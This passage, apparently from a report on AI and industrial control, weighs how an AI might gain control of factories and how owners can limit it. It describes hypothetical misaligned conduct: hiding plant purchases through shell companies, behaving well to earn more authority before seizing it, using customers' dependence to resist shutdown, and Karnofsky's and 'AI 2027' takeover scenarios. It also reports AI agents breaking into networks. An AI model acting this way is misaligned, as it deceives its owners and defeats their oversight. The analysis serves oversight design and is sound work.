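In the earlier price example, a shaft maker earned $4 on each shaft until its rivals caught up, and $1 afterwards. Suppose its plant makes 500,000 shafts a year and a second plant costs $5 million. The firm could pay for the second plant in two and a half years at $4 a shaft, or in ten years at $1. Two plants earn twice as much as one, but doubling again means buying two more, so every doubling takes as long as the first.

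A loan would shorten the wait, but a bank would ask what the money was for. The AI would also need commercial authority and owners who leave the profit in the firm. If they take it out each year as dividends, the AI can expand only by hiding some of the money or borrowing.

The law is another obstacle. No major legal system lets an AI own a factory, so a plant it buys with the firm's money belongs to the firm, and the firm's owners choose who runs it. To buy a plant without their knowledge, the AI would need a person or a shell company to hold it, and would have to hide the purchase in the firm's accounts. An auditor, the bank or the seller could discover this.

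There is very little public evidence of AI making large amounts of money on its own. The AI-run snack shop in Anthropic's office eventually made a profit, but not nearly enough to buy a factory.

### Being given more

An AI can expand much faster if people hand it existing plants than if it has to build new ones. Copying software costs almost nothing, and each plant comes with its own machines, workers and customers. The AI needs only a good record, or at least a good reputation, and owners who want to save money. Any owner can refuse, the developer can withdraw the model, and an insurer or regulator can object. But a firm that refuses may be unable to match its competitors' prices, and this pressure drives Critch's production web.

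An AI's good record is also weaker evidence than it seems that the AI can be trusted with more control. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes hostile AI systems that are "mostly behaving themselves" while companies give them larger roles. They wait because an early, isolated attempt to take power would fail.

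Even a misaligned AI has a reason to behave well if it expects to be given more control. In the earlier calculation about seizing a production line, an AI with 300 days to work needed about a 51% chance of success before an attempt was worthwhile. If the owners were going to give it a second line after 100 days of good conduct, it would make 50,000 units without taking any risk, compared with 59,000 from a successful seizure, so it would need a chance of about 85%. The owners can therefore learn little from its behaviour before it gets the second line about what it will do afterwards, when it may have nothing more to wait for.

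### Making others depend on it

An AI that runs a plant can use customers' dependence on the plant's products as leverage over them, without controlling their equipment. As with the withheld shafts, this works only on customers who have little stock and no quick substitute.

In February 1997, a fire in Japan destroyed a plant belonging to Aisin Seiki, which made nearly all of Toyota's supply of a small metal brake valve. Toyota had at most a few days' stock and soon had to stop most of its Japanese assembly lines. Other suppliers, including firms that had never made the valve, improvised production on general-purpose machine tools. Toyota was back to nearly normal output less than two weeks after the fire.

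Dependence on one plant can be severe but end quickly if other people have machines, skills and a reason to help. Customers can prepare by keeping more stock or a second supplier. Replacing Aisin's output would have been harder if the same AI had run its plant and all the workshops that stepped in. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would then control the substitutes too, and the car maker could have to choose among offers from copies of the same system.

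### Building more machines

An AI that has to buy factories can expand only as fast as others build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a faster possibility, an "industrial explosion", which is a rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial growth as machines and AI make more machines and AI.

Machines have so far needed people. A factory owner who doubles the number of machines but not the number of workers will leave some machines idle, so labour eventually limits growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear in roughly four steps:

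1. AI speeds up research in robotics until robots can do most skilled manual work cheaply.
2. Robots extract materials, make parts, and assemble more robots, factories and power plants.
3. Some of the factories produce chips, which run more AI to control the robots.
4. The larger industrial base builds the next round of expansion, and does so faster if the extra AI has made it more efficient.

They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to build the first good robots, perhaps with AI designing them and managing the work. After that, they think output could double every few years or even months.

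One of their examples starts from the time it takes to build new power plants and high-tech factories, which is about one to three years, excluding permit delays. If a fully automated factory can produce another in two years, and three quarters of such factories are doing so at any time, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half.

Another example starts from the price of a humanoid robot, which is about $100,000. The robot could work around the clock, roughly five times as long as an employee. If it replaced five workers who each earn $50,000 a year, it would save $250,000 a year, less perhaps $25,000 for power and repairs, and would pay for itself in under six months. If its owner spent all of the savings on more robots, their number could double in the same time. But the calculation assumes the robot can do the workers' jobs, and MacAskill and Moorhouse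 themselves compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

Manufacturers still make few humanoid robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that they made about 10,000 a year, and the research firm Omdia later estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025. Ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms fixed in one place, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new ones in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, 9% more than a year earlier. Some already help make robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has reportedly run robot assembly for up to 30 days without staff, though people designed the line, maintain it and supply its parts.

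### What could slow the machines down

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent this, and thought the same of shortages of land, energy and capital, slow automation, and AI too unreliable to use widely. But they gave only about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

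There is enough land and energy for industry to grow a great deal. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries around a thousand times as much energy as people use. Collecting that energy is harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing enough solar power to increase energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper with current panels. Known and estimated deposits hold less than 7 billion tons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think better mining or other materials could close the gap, which is plausible over decades but too slow to help with factories built next year.

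Capital, the stock of machines and buildings, may be the tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% growth requires only doubling the best rate on record. This is a reasonable point about a whole economy with a capable AI workforce, but 30% is still well beyond anything industry has done, and China could copy machines that other countries had already developed.

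Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, distinguish software from hardware because developers can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They are worried about very fast progress in AI, but they accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time.

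Such an expansion is also hard to hide. Planning authorities, electricity companies, landowners and chip makers would all have to cooperate, and any of them could delay it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a country that waived its permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, which would put pressure on other countries to do the same. Even under that pressure, governments would still be choosing to let the factories be built.

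### How long the growth would take

An AI-run group of plants with 1% of an industry's capacity would have to grow a hundredfold, or double about 6.6 times, to match the industry's present size. How long this takes depends on the doubling time.

| Time per doubling | What it corresponds to | Time from 1% to full present size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Robots whose savings all go into more robots | 3.3 years |
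| 1 year | An illustration | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | Three quarters of automated factories building more factories | 17 years |
| 5 years | An illustration | 33 years |
| 7 years | Growth of 10% a year, as in China's boom | 48 years |
| 8 years | Growth of 9% a year, as in the world's industrial robots | 53 years |

The slowest growth in the table has happened, while the fastest would need machines that nobody has built. People who disagree about whether AI could take over an industry are therefore often disagreeing about the first column.

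The number of doublings needed also depends on the starting point. If the metal-parts plant had 0.01% of its industry's capacity rather than 1%, it would need 13.3 doublings to match the industry's present size, twice as many. The group would then have about half of the total capacity if the other firms did not grow, and less if they did.

Exponential growth also leaves less time to react than one might expect from the early figures. If the group doubles in size every year, it reaches 16% of the industry's present size after four years, when it might look like a successful company. It would then reach 100% in another 2.6 years, before a competition authority could finish a three-year investigation that began at the 16% mark.

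### The tenth that it has to buy

Even a very large group of plants may depend on outside suppliers. Suppose it makes 90% of its inputs and buys the rest, including the controllers for its furnaces. If the suppliers stop selling, the furnaces keep working until their controllers fail and the spares run out. After that they make nothing, even though the group can still make 90% of its inputs. If the spares last 60 days, the group has 60 days to find a replacement. Growth makes the problem bigger, because after 6.6 doublings the group needs about a hundred times as many controllers.

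A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu makes the same point about a whole economy. They suppose that AI can do every task cheaply except for a share f. People and resources then move to the tasks that remain, and total output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) / ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that says how poorly one task can stand in for another. The further it is below zero, the worse the bottlenecks. If AI cannot do a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, output rises by a factor of 0.1^(−2), or 100. With ρ at −2, it rises about 32-fold.

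Output can therefore grow a hundredfold while people still do a tenth of the tasks. But in the same model, output would fall to zero if those people stopped working, since no amount of the other tasks can replace theirs. Economists usually treat this remaining tenth as a bottleneck, but it is also a safeguard against losing control, because it lets people stop all production however much output has grown.

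The safeguard works only if suppliers know they have a reason to stop selling and can afford to stop. If 50 firms make suitable bearings, all 50 must refuse. A firm can cut off the supply alone only if nobody else makes its product, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. A supplier that sells most of its output to the AI-run group may go bankrupt if it refuses, and one that has handed its own decisions to a copy of the same AI may never refuse.

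An AI that expected to be refused a part would have a reason to stockpile it or learn to make it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022. Chinese firms have fallen behind as a result, but they have also stockpiled and smuggled chips and developed substitutes. Refusing to supply a part can delay the buyer for years, though perhaps not for decades.

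### Breaking in

An AI that gains unauthorised access to existing machines does not need to build or buy them. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported in October 2026 that two AI models had met all eight goals it set them on a mock factory network. People approved every physical action, and one gateway was already connected to 14 devices. Booz Allen designed the test itself and declined to name the models, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report.

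The company also sells AI-based defences against such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). It therefore gains if customers are alarmed. Its result is still evidence, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Government testers have seen comparable skill in a simulated office network. Two OpenAI models took over the network, which was well protected but had no human defenders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

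The gateway matters most for spread because whoever controlled it could reach all 14 devices, which engineers had connected to it for ordinary reasons. In a real plant, how far an AI's control could spread may depend less on its skill than on connections that someone made years earlier and forgot. An AI running the plant might have legitimate access to such a gateway from its first day.

An AI with this kind of access could do damage in many places at once, but such access is a poor way to run an industry. A furnace under an intruder's control still needs steel, fuel and maintenance. Suppliers expect payment, and workers will notice if the schedule makes no sense. Once the staff realise what has happened, they can disconnect the equipment, restore the old settings or stop loading the furnace. To keep producing, the AI would have to hide its control or persuade people to accept it.

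That makes unauthorised access more useful when combined with the other routes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so using computers they had been given for a task. An AI with purchasing authority could similarly use a price list stolen from a competitor to win contracts, and the plants it then bought would look like the result of good management.

### Karnofsky's headquarters

Two well-known scenarios combine several of these routes. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. He assumed for the sake of argument that people consistently build hostile AI systems that cooperate with one another, and left the reasons for later essays.

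He starts by estimating how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once. He supposes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number might grow into the billions.

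Because people could still switch off the computers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safely. They might use bribes, threats or honest promises to get people to rent it for them. Or they might run their own projects on a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. From there they could buy more property, build more factories and eventually make weapons, with help from AIs that people had already put in charge of robots or military equipment.

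Karnofsky calls this part "necessarily speculative". The number of copies is the best-supported step. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, if running costs stay at today's level. That is far fewer than 300 million, but still a very large workforce. However, the copies could not do physical work without equipment. To harden a shaft, for example, they would need someone to give them a furnace.

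### The robot economy in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how an AI could gain control of industry with government help. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI appears trustworthy and American leaders fear falling behind China, so they set up special economic zones where AI can build factories and robots without the usual rules. The robot economy doubles in less than a year, helped by trade with the ordinary economy. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people, and it kills them with biological weapons.

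| Step | Scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies run huge numbers of copies | Both | Good, since companies already run many copies of one model |
| People give AI more authority because it performs well | Both | Some, mostly from software companies |
| AIs cooperate in ways nobody authorised | Both | Some, from the 2026 incidents |
| AI gets property that people cannot shut down | Karnofsky | No public case |
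| Governments hand industrial zones to AI | "AI 2027" | No public case, though such zones exist for ordinary firms |
| Robots build most of what they need | Both | A few automated assembly lines that rely on outside parts |
| AI defeats humanity | Both | None |

The evidence is strongest for steps that involve only software and weakest for steps that involve buildings and machines. This is partly because software came first, so the table might be different in ten years.

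In the other ending of "AI 2027", the developers slow down and make an AI that obeys them. People survive, though a small committee has most of the power. A robot economy grows and factories multiply in both endings, and "AI 2027" attributes the different outcomes to whose instructions the AI follows when it runs the factories.

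## Whether authority can be limited and taken back

In "AI 2027", governments give AI far more authority over industry than any system is known to have now. Most present deployments run within limits that engineers set. It is unclear whether those limits will last as AI becomes more useful, and whether an owner who has come to rely on an AI could still remove it.

### How much authority AI systems have now

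The best-documented industrial case is the cooling of Google's data centres. At first, an AI from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only gave advice, and managers decided whether to follow it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) then announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that saves the most energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks those actions before carrying them out, Cooling Post reports. ITOps Times lists eight safety mechanisms in all, and staff can take over if an action looks too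 risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*.

A chemical plant has a similar arrangement. In early 2022, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced workers had previously set by hand. The plant's owner adopted it permanently the next year. Both systems are narrow, and neither could order a spare part or write an email. They act within limits, like an AI at the second of the four levels in the metal-parts plant.

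General-purpose AI has gone further in laboratories. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4. Coscientist planned chemical reactions and wrote the commands for the machines that carried them out, though people still moved the sample plates between machines. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory, to find cheaper ways of making proteins. GPT-5 could choose only experiments that the equipment could perform, and these used small volumes of liquid.

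In industrial control, language models mostly help engineers. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts controller code, which an engineer is supposed to check. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes one from Mitsubishi Electric that will draw symbols for operators' screens. The company's marketing manager also expects AI to help control systems detect new equipment and configure themselves, which would give AI much more authority. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have let language-model agents plan and start production steps themselves, though only on a small demonstration system.

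Most factory robots repeat programmed movements. Newer ones, such as the humanoid robots made by the company Figure, learn their movements from data. Figure says its robots loaded sheet metal for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they did only this job, at one station.

| Deployment | Kind of AI | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Narrow | Acts within limits |
| Yokogawa's distillation column | Narrow | Acts within limits |
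| Coscientist and the Ginkgo laboratory | General-purpose | Chooses experiments, within what the equipment allows |
| Assistants for control engineers | General-purpose | Advises and drafts |
| Stuttgart's demonstration system | General-purpose | Runs production steps, in a laboratory |
| Figure's robots at BMW | Learned, but used for one job | Acts within one workstation |

No general-purpose AI freely runs a working plant in any of these cases, but these are deployments that companies and researchers chose to publicise. Some AI use is unknown even to the firm where it happens. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, for instance to find faults or write code. In a 2025 IBM study that Food Engineering cites, 20% of respondents said they had suffered a data breach involving shadow AI. The study covered business computing in general, so it gives no rate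 for factories. Still, a technician who copies a chatbot's code into a furnace controller has given the chatbot some influence over the furnace, and the firm can't limit that influence if it doesn't know about it.

### Why firms grant more

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists access, permissions and criticality as three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control of it. Access and permissions closely match the affordances and permissions that Stix and colleagues describe. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, and it is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing.

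Criticality can rise while access and permissions stay the same. If the metal-parts firm's only competitor closes, car makers will depend on the firm's shafts, and the furnace its AI runs will become important without anyone at the firm having made a decision about the AI. For this reason, Stix and colleagues recommend repeating any review of an AI's authority at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes.

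Bengio and colleagues describe pressure from economic incentives, strategic rivalry and the belief that early adopters will keep their advantage. Firms may also cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. The pressure on Google was more ordinary. According to ITPro, the company let its AI act by itself after feedback from the people who ran the data centres day to day. Google had reported energy savings of about 40% when people carried out the AI's recommendations, and about 30% for the autonomous version. The two figures come from different trials, so they don't show that autonomy made the AI worse, but they suggest that an owner may hand over control mainly to spare staff the work of checking.

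Operators can also give AI authority by buying equipment that has AI built in. CISA notes that some industrial devices now include AI, and that the AI may need an internet connection to work. The agency advises buyers to demand contracts that list every AI feature and let the operator disable each one.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but this would hardly count as loss of control in the researchers' sense, since people could still stop the agents. Bengio and colleagues make no recommendation on how far to restrict AI in critical settings. Tight restrictions would give up some of the benefits, while loose ones would be dangerous if the safeguards proved poor.

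### Deciding what the plant's AI needs

Stix and colleagues propose limiting authority by first deciding whether the deployment context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction would do severe harm and that complexity or lack of time would let it spread. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The metal-parts plant is not high-stakes by this standard, but they recommend checking for chains of failures in ordinary contexts too.

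The next step is to go through the affordances one at a time, asking whether the task requires each one, what actions it would make possible, and how permissions could narrow them. For an AI that runs the line and buys steel, the result might look like this:

| Affordance | Needed? | Permission | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace set point | Yes | A band of temperatures built into the controller | A week of shafts hardened at the wrong end of the band |
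| Conveyor speed | Yes | Only speeds that engineers have tested at that temperature | Low output |
| Interlock settings | No | None | None by this route |
| Stock records | Yes | Read only | Bad decisions based on wrong records |
| Steel orders | Yes | Approved suppliers, up to $50,000 a month | A month's supply of the wrong steel |
| Messages to customers | Partly | Drafts that a person sends | Misleading drafts |
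| Open internet access | No | None | None by this route |

What a limit covers and how it is enforced matter as much as its size. Suppose the firm caps each steel order at $5,000 but doesn't cap the monthly total. An AI that places 20 orders a day can spend $100,000 a day, or $3 million before an accountant checks the books after 30 days. A monthly cap of $50,000 limits the loss to that amount if the bank enforces it. If the cap exists only in the AI's instructions, the AI can exceed it, just as it can exceed a temperature band that the controller doesn't enforce.

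Stix and colleagues also advise considering how an AI's permissions affect human oversight. Requiring a person to approve every action can weaken it. An AI that adjusts a furnace every five minutes makes 288 changes a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours, and the person would probably start approving changes without reading them. If the AI may make small changes alone and only 5% need approval, the checking takes about half an hour a day.

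The last step is to plan for an AI that persuades people to give it more authority. The plant could require someone outside the production line to approve any extension of that authority, using measurements the AI did not supply.

### A chain of permitted actions

An AI can do a lot of damage without breaking any of these limits. Suppose a temperature sensor drifts and reads 15 degrees too high. The AI turns the furnace down, staying within its allowed range, and the shafts come out too soft. They fail the hardness tests, so the AI fills the day's orders from stock and buys steel to make replacements. It hardens the replacements at the same wrong temperature. After two days the stock is gone, the month's steel budget is spent, and the car maker's line stops.

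Each permission was reasonable by itself, so someone has to review them together to break the chain of events. A second sensor would detect the drift, a rule could alert a person when the tests reject more than 2% of shafts, and another rule could stop the AI from using the last day's stock without approval. The sensor would prevent only this fault, but the two rules would also work for faults nobody has thought of, because they respond to the consequences.

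Stix and colleagues do not expect their approach to work indefinitely. Limits make an AI less useful, so the incentive to loosen them grows as the AI becomes more capable. This problem is already visible in ordinary business. A much more advanced AI might also persuade people to remove the limits, or find a way around them. The evidence on this is mixed, since AI agents have got around computer security but have not defeated a limit built into physical equipment.

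### What the guidance from CISA and its partners adds

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners advises infrastructure operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from the live plant, first on simple test systems and later with real hardware attached. The guidance also advises them to limit AI that actively controls equipment without a person in the loop.

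It advises plants to send data out to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the control network. This is enough for an AI that only recommends maintenance, but the furnace AI has to send commands back into that network, so it needs the other measures more. These include logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and a minimum level of performance below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

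The agencies want emergency plans to state how to bypass or replace the AI. They also suggest training staff to check its output against other evidence, including their own senses. A worker who sees that a furnace is glowing the wrong colour has information that the AI can't alter.

The guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure, which doesn't include a small shaft maker. It also contains little about money, so a firm could follow it closely and still let an AI sign contracts. CISA also acknowledges that current AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety certification that industrial plants require.

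### Interlocks that the AI cannot command

An interlock gives much less protection if the AI has access to it, as the earlier calculation on shared causes of failure showed. An interlock with its own sensor, logic and fuel cut-off works whether the AI is mistaken, malicious or switched off, so the owner doesn't have to know which of these is true.

Interlocks protect only against dangers that engineers foresaw and can measure. A furnace interlock responds to temperature and cannot detect soft shafts, a bad contract or a false stock report. Some commercial limits are close to interlocks. For example, a bank may refuse payments above a set amount or require a second signature.

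Owners may also weaken interlocks themselves. An AI that runs the furnace near its limit to save time will trip the interlock more often, and every trip stops production. A manager who sees ten stoppages a month has a strong reason to raise the threshold. The AI can cause this change without communicating with the manager, and preventing it is management's responsibility.

### European duties and their dates

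The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and design for human oversight. The people overseeing the AI must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

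These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported both new dates.

Manufacturing is not on the list of infrastructure, so the metal-parts plant falls mainly under separate rules on machine safety. Even at a power company, it may be unclear which systems count as safety components. The Act's introduction describes these as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as monitors of water pressure. An AI that adjusts a power station's output to save fuel is part of how the station functions, so its supplier could argue that it is not a safety component. It might still count, because the Act's general definition includes components whose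 failure endangers people. High-risk systems on the market before the deadline are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

### Switching off the AI and stopping the furnace

When an AI runs a furnace, its stop button halts the software, and the furnace then does whatever engineers have set up its controller to do. If the controller keeps the last command it received, a fuel valve that was 60% open stays 60% open and the furnace goes on heating. If the controller closes the valve, the steel inside cools too slowly and is ruined, and the conveyor may warp if it stops in the heat. To stop safely, the plant has to cut the fuel, keep the conveyor moving until the furnace is empty, and leave the cooling water running for hours afterwards.

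In some plants, part of the process continues after a stop command, and other equipment has to keep working to manage it. When the earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% of full power. The tsunami knocked out the electricity for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

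Handing control to an operator or another system is usually better than stopping. Control engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a handover in which the new controller starts from a valve's current position and adjusts it gradually. Without this, if the valve is at 60% and the operator's manual dial is at 20%, the valve would jump to 20% when the operator takes over. Google kept ordinary rule-based control as a backup for its cooling AI. Such a backup is easy to keep for one narrow task but much harder for a general-purpose AI that has taken over scheduling, maintenance, purchasing and customer relations, because no older system does all of those.

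Withdrawing commercial authority takes further steps. Orders the AI has placed are still on their way, scheduled payments will still go out, and a supplier who dealt with it in good faith may be able to enforce the contract. The firm has to cancel passwords, notify the bank and suppliers, and find out what the AI has agreed to. Finding out could take weeks if the AI kept the only records.

### How long a plant can manage without its AI

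Suppose the firm switches off its AI to investigate a fault, and customers hold two days' stock. If staff can make a share m of normal output by hand, the stock lasts

2 / (1 − m)

days.

| Output by hand | Days until customers run out |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 50% of normal | 4 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 100% | Never |

If the investigation takes ten days and the firm has two days' stock, it needs to manage 80% of normal output without the AI. Otherwise it must choose between letting its customers down and turning a suspect AI back on. With four days' stock, 60% would be enough.

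In every row of the table, the owner has the same legal right to switch off the AI, but in the first row doing so would stop a car factory within two days.

### Ukraine's return to manual operation

The best-known case of people taking back control by hand followed a cyberattack in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity companies, cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and damaged equipment the companies used for remote control. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

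The recovery worked because the breakers had hand controls and the companies could send out enough staff who knew what to do. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American grid systems lacked such manual backups, so recovery there might take longer. In 2019 Congress ordered a study of whether older, non-digital devices and manual controls could protect the most important parts of the US grid.

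Closing a breaker is simple, however, and the staff had done it before. No AI had been running the Ukrainian grid, so nobody had to reconstruct the reasoning behind thousands of settings. The case shows that people can take over a fairly simple system from remote control and run it by hand at short notice, if they have kept the means to do so. A plant where an AI has spent five years refining the temperature and timing for 200 kinds of part would be harder to take over, unless the firm had recorded those settings in a form people could use.

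### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, why the people who are supposed to take over may be unable to. Designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the jobs that no one has managed to automate, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge saw three problems with this:

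- Manual skill fades without use, and a takeover calls for more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.
- An operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. She noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In an emergency nobody has that half hour.
- People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a motivated person's attention lapses after about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

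Bainbridge also argued that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster and uses more information than the person can. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This describes the supervisor of an AI-run production line quite well, although she was writing about the process-control computers of the early 1980s.

Later evidence supports her in part. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their hand-flying largely intact, even among those who seldom practised it. Their mental skills had declined more, and they had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step, and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that the metal-parts plant's former operators would still know how to turn the valve but might struggle to decide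 when to turn it.

A 2025 study of Polish doctors is more worrying. After the doctors had used AI for only a few months to help find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before their clinics introduced it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

Operators who once ran the line by hand also leave. If the metal-parts firm has ten of them and 20% of those remaining leave each year, about three are left after five years and one after ten. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

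She suggested that operators stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by training on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least experience. If the metal-parts plant runs three shifts a day, and one shift a month is run manually at 60% of normal output, it loses less than half a percent of the month's production. Keeping enough people to run that shift costs far more than the lost production. Six operators at $60,000 each would cost $360,000 a year, which is 18% of the firm's profit when it earns $4 on each of 500,000 shafts, and 72% when competition has reduced the profit per shaft to $1.

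### Nominal and effective authority

In their August 2026 review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal authority, the formal right to decide, from effective control during an incident. They give four reasons why people with nominal authority may lack effective control. Operators may trust the AI too much. The AI may pursue its stated objective in a way that defeats that objective's purpose, behave differently once conditions change, or act faster than people can check and approve its actions.

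One proposal is to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including every human step. In the tank from the earlier example, suppose an alarm sounds 10 minutes before the liquid overflows, and there is no automatic switch. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 3 to check that it is real, 4 to reach a supervisor, 3 to get approval and 1 to close the valve. That makes 12 minutes, so the tank overflows. If the operator may close the valve without asking, the response takes 5 minutes and the tank does not overflow. But if the AI has raised the inflow so that the tank would overflow 5 minutes after the alarm, even this faster response leaves no time to spare. The company has full authority over the valve in all three cases, but that authority prevents an overflow only if the operator can close the valve in time.

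The trading firm Knight Capital had a similar experience on 1 August 2012, when faulty software began sending unintended orders to the stock market. The firm's staff had the authority to stop it, but for about 45 minutes they couldn't find the cause, and they made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Knight lost over $460 million, and investors soon had to rescue it. The software was much simpler than a general-purpose AI, and the firm owned every machine it ran on.

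Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI has narrow permissions, works in isolation from other systems, needs human approval for some actions, and can have its changes reversed. They also say explanations should help an operator decide whether to trust the AI, override it or switch to another method, which a general account of its reasoning may not do.

The review synthesizes 226 sources and does not test these measures. Only 40 of the sources bear on control authority, and the review cautions that such counts reflect what people have written about, not how often control fails. The distinction between formal and effective control doesn't depend on those counts, because Knight's 45 minutes are enough to show that it is real.

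### Limits that hold and limits that weaken

Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that people can keep control without solving the problem of an AI's objectives looks reasonable for plants like Google's data centres, where the AI has one job, a separate system checks its commands, and people can take over. A limit that a controller, a bank or an interlock enforces doesn't rely on the AI's good behaviour, and a firm that regularly practises running without the AI knows that it can.

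Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that economic pressure will eventually give some AI enough authority to cause a loss of control, and that some malfunction will then probably trigger it, because no one can guarantee that software will never fail. How soon that would happen depends on the rate of such malfunctions, which is unknown. If the chance is 1% each year, the chance over a century is 63%. At 0.01% a year, it is about 1%. Good limits on the AI's authority would lower both the rate and the damage.

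Sienicki and Sienicki's point about pressure is harder to answer. They describe the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, restrain and interrupt them. They note that a growing gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards have enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. In the metal-parts plant, the AI's permissions could stay the same for ten years while the margin shrinks as operators retire, the old control software stops working with new machines, and customers keep less stock because deliveries have been so reliable.

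An AI is also harder to switch off when many firms depend on it. A single shaft maker that switches off its AI can hire a few retired operators or ask a competitor to fill its orders. If 100 plants share an AI and its developer discovers a dangerous flaw, there won't be enough operators or spare capacity for all of them. The developer would then have to either leave the flawed AI running or stop all 100 plants at once.
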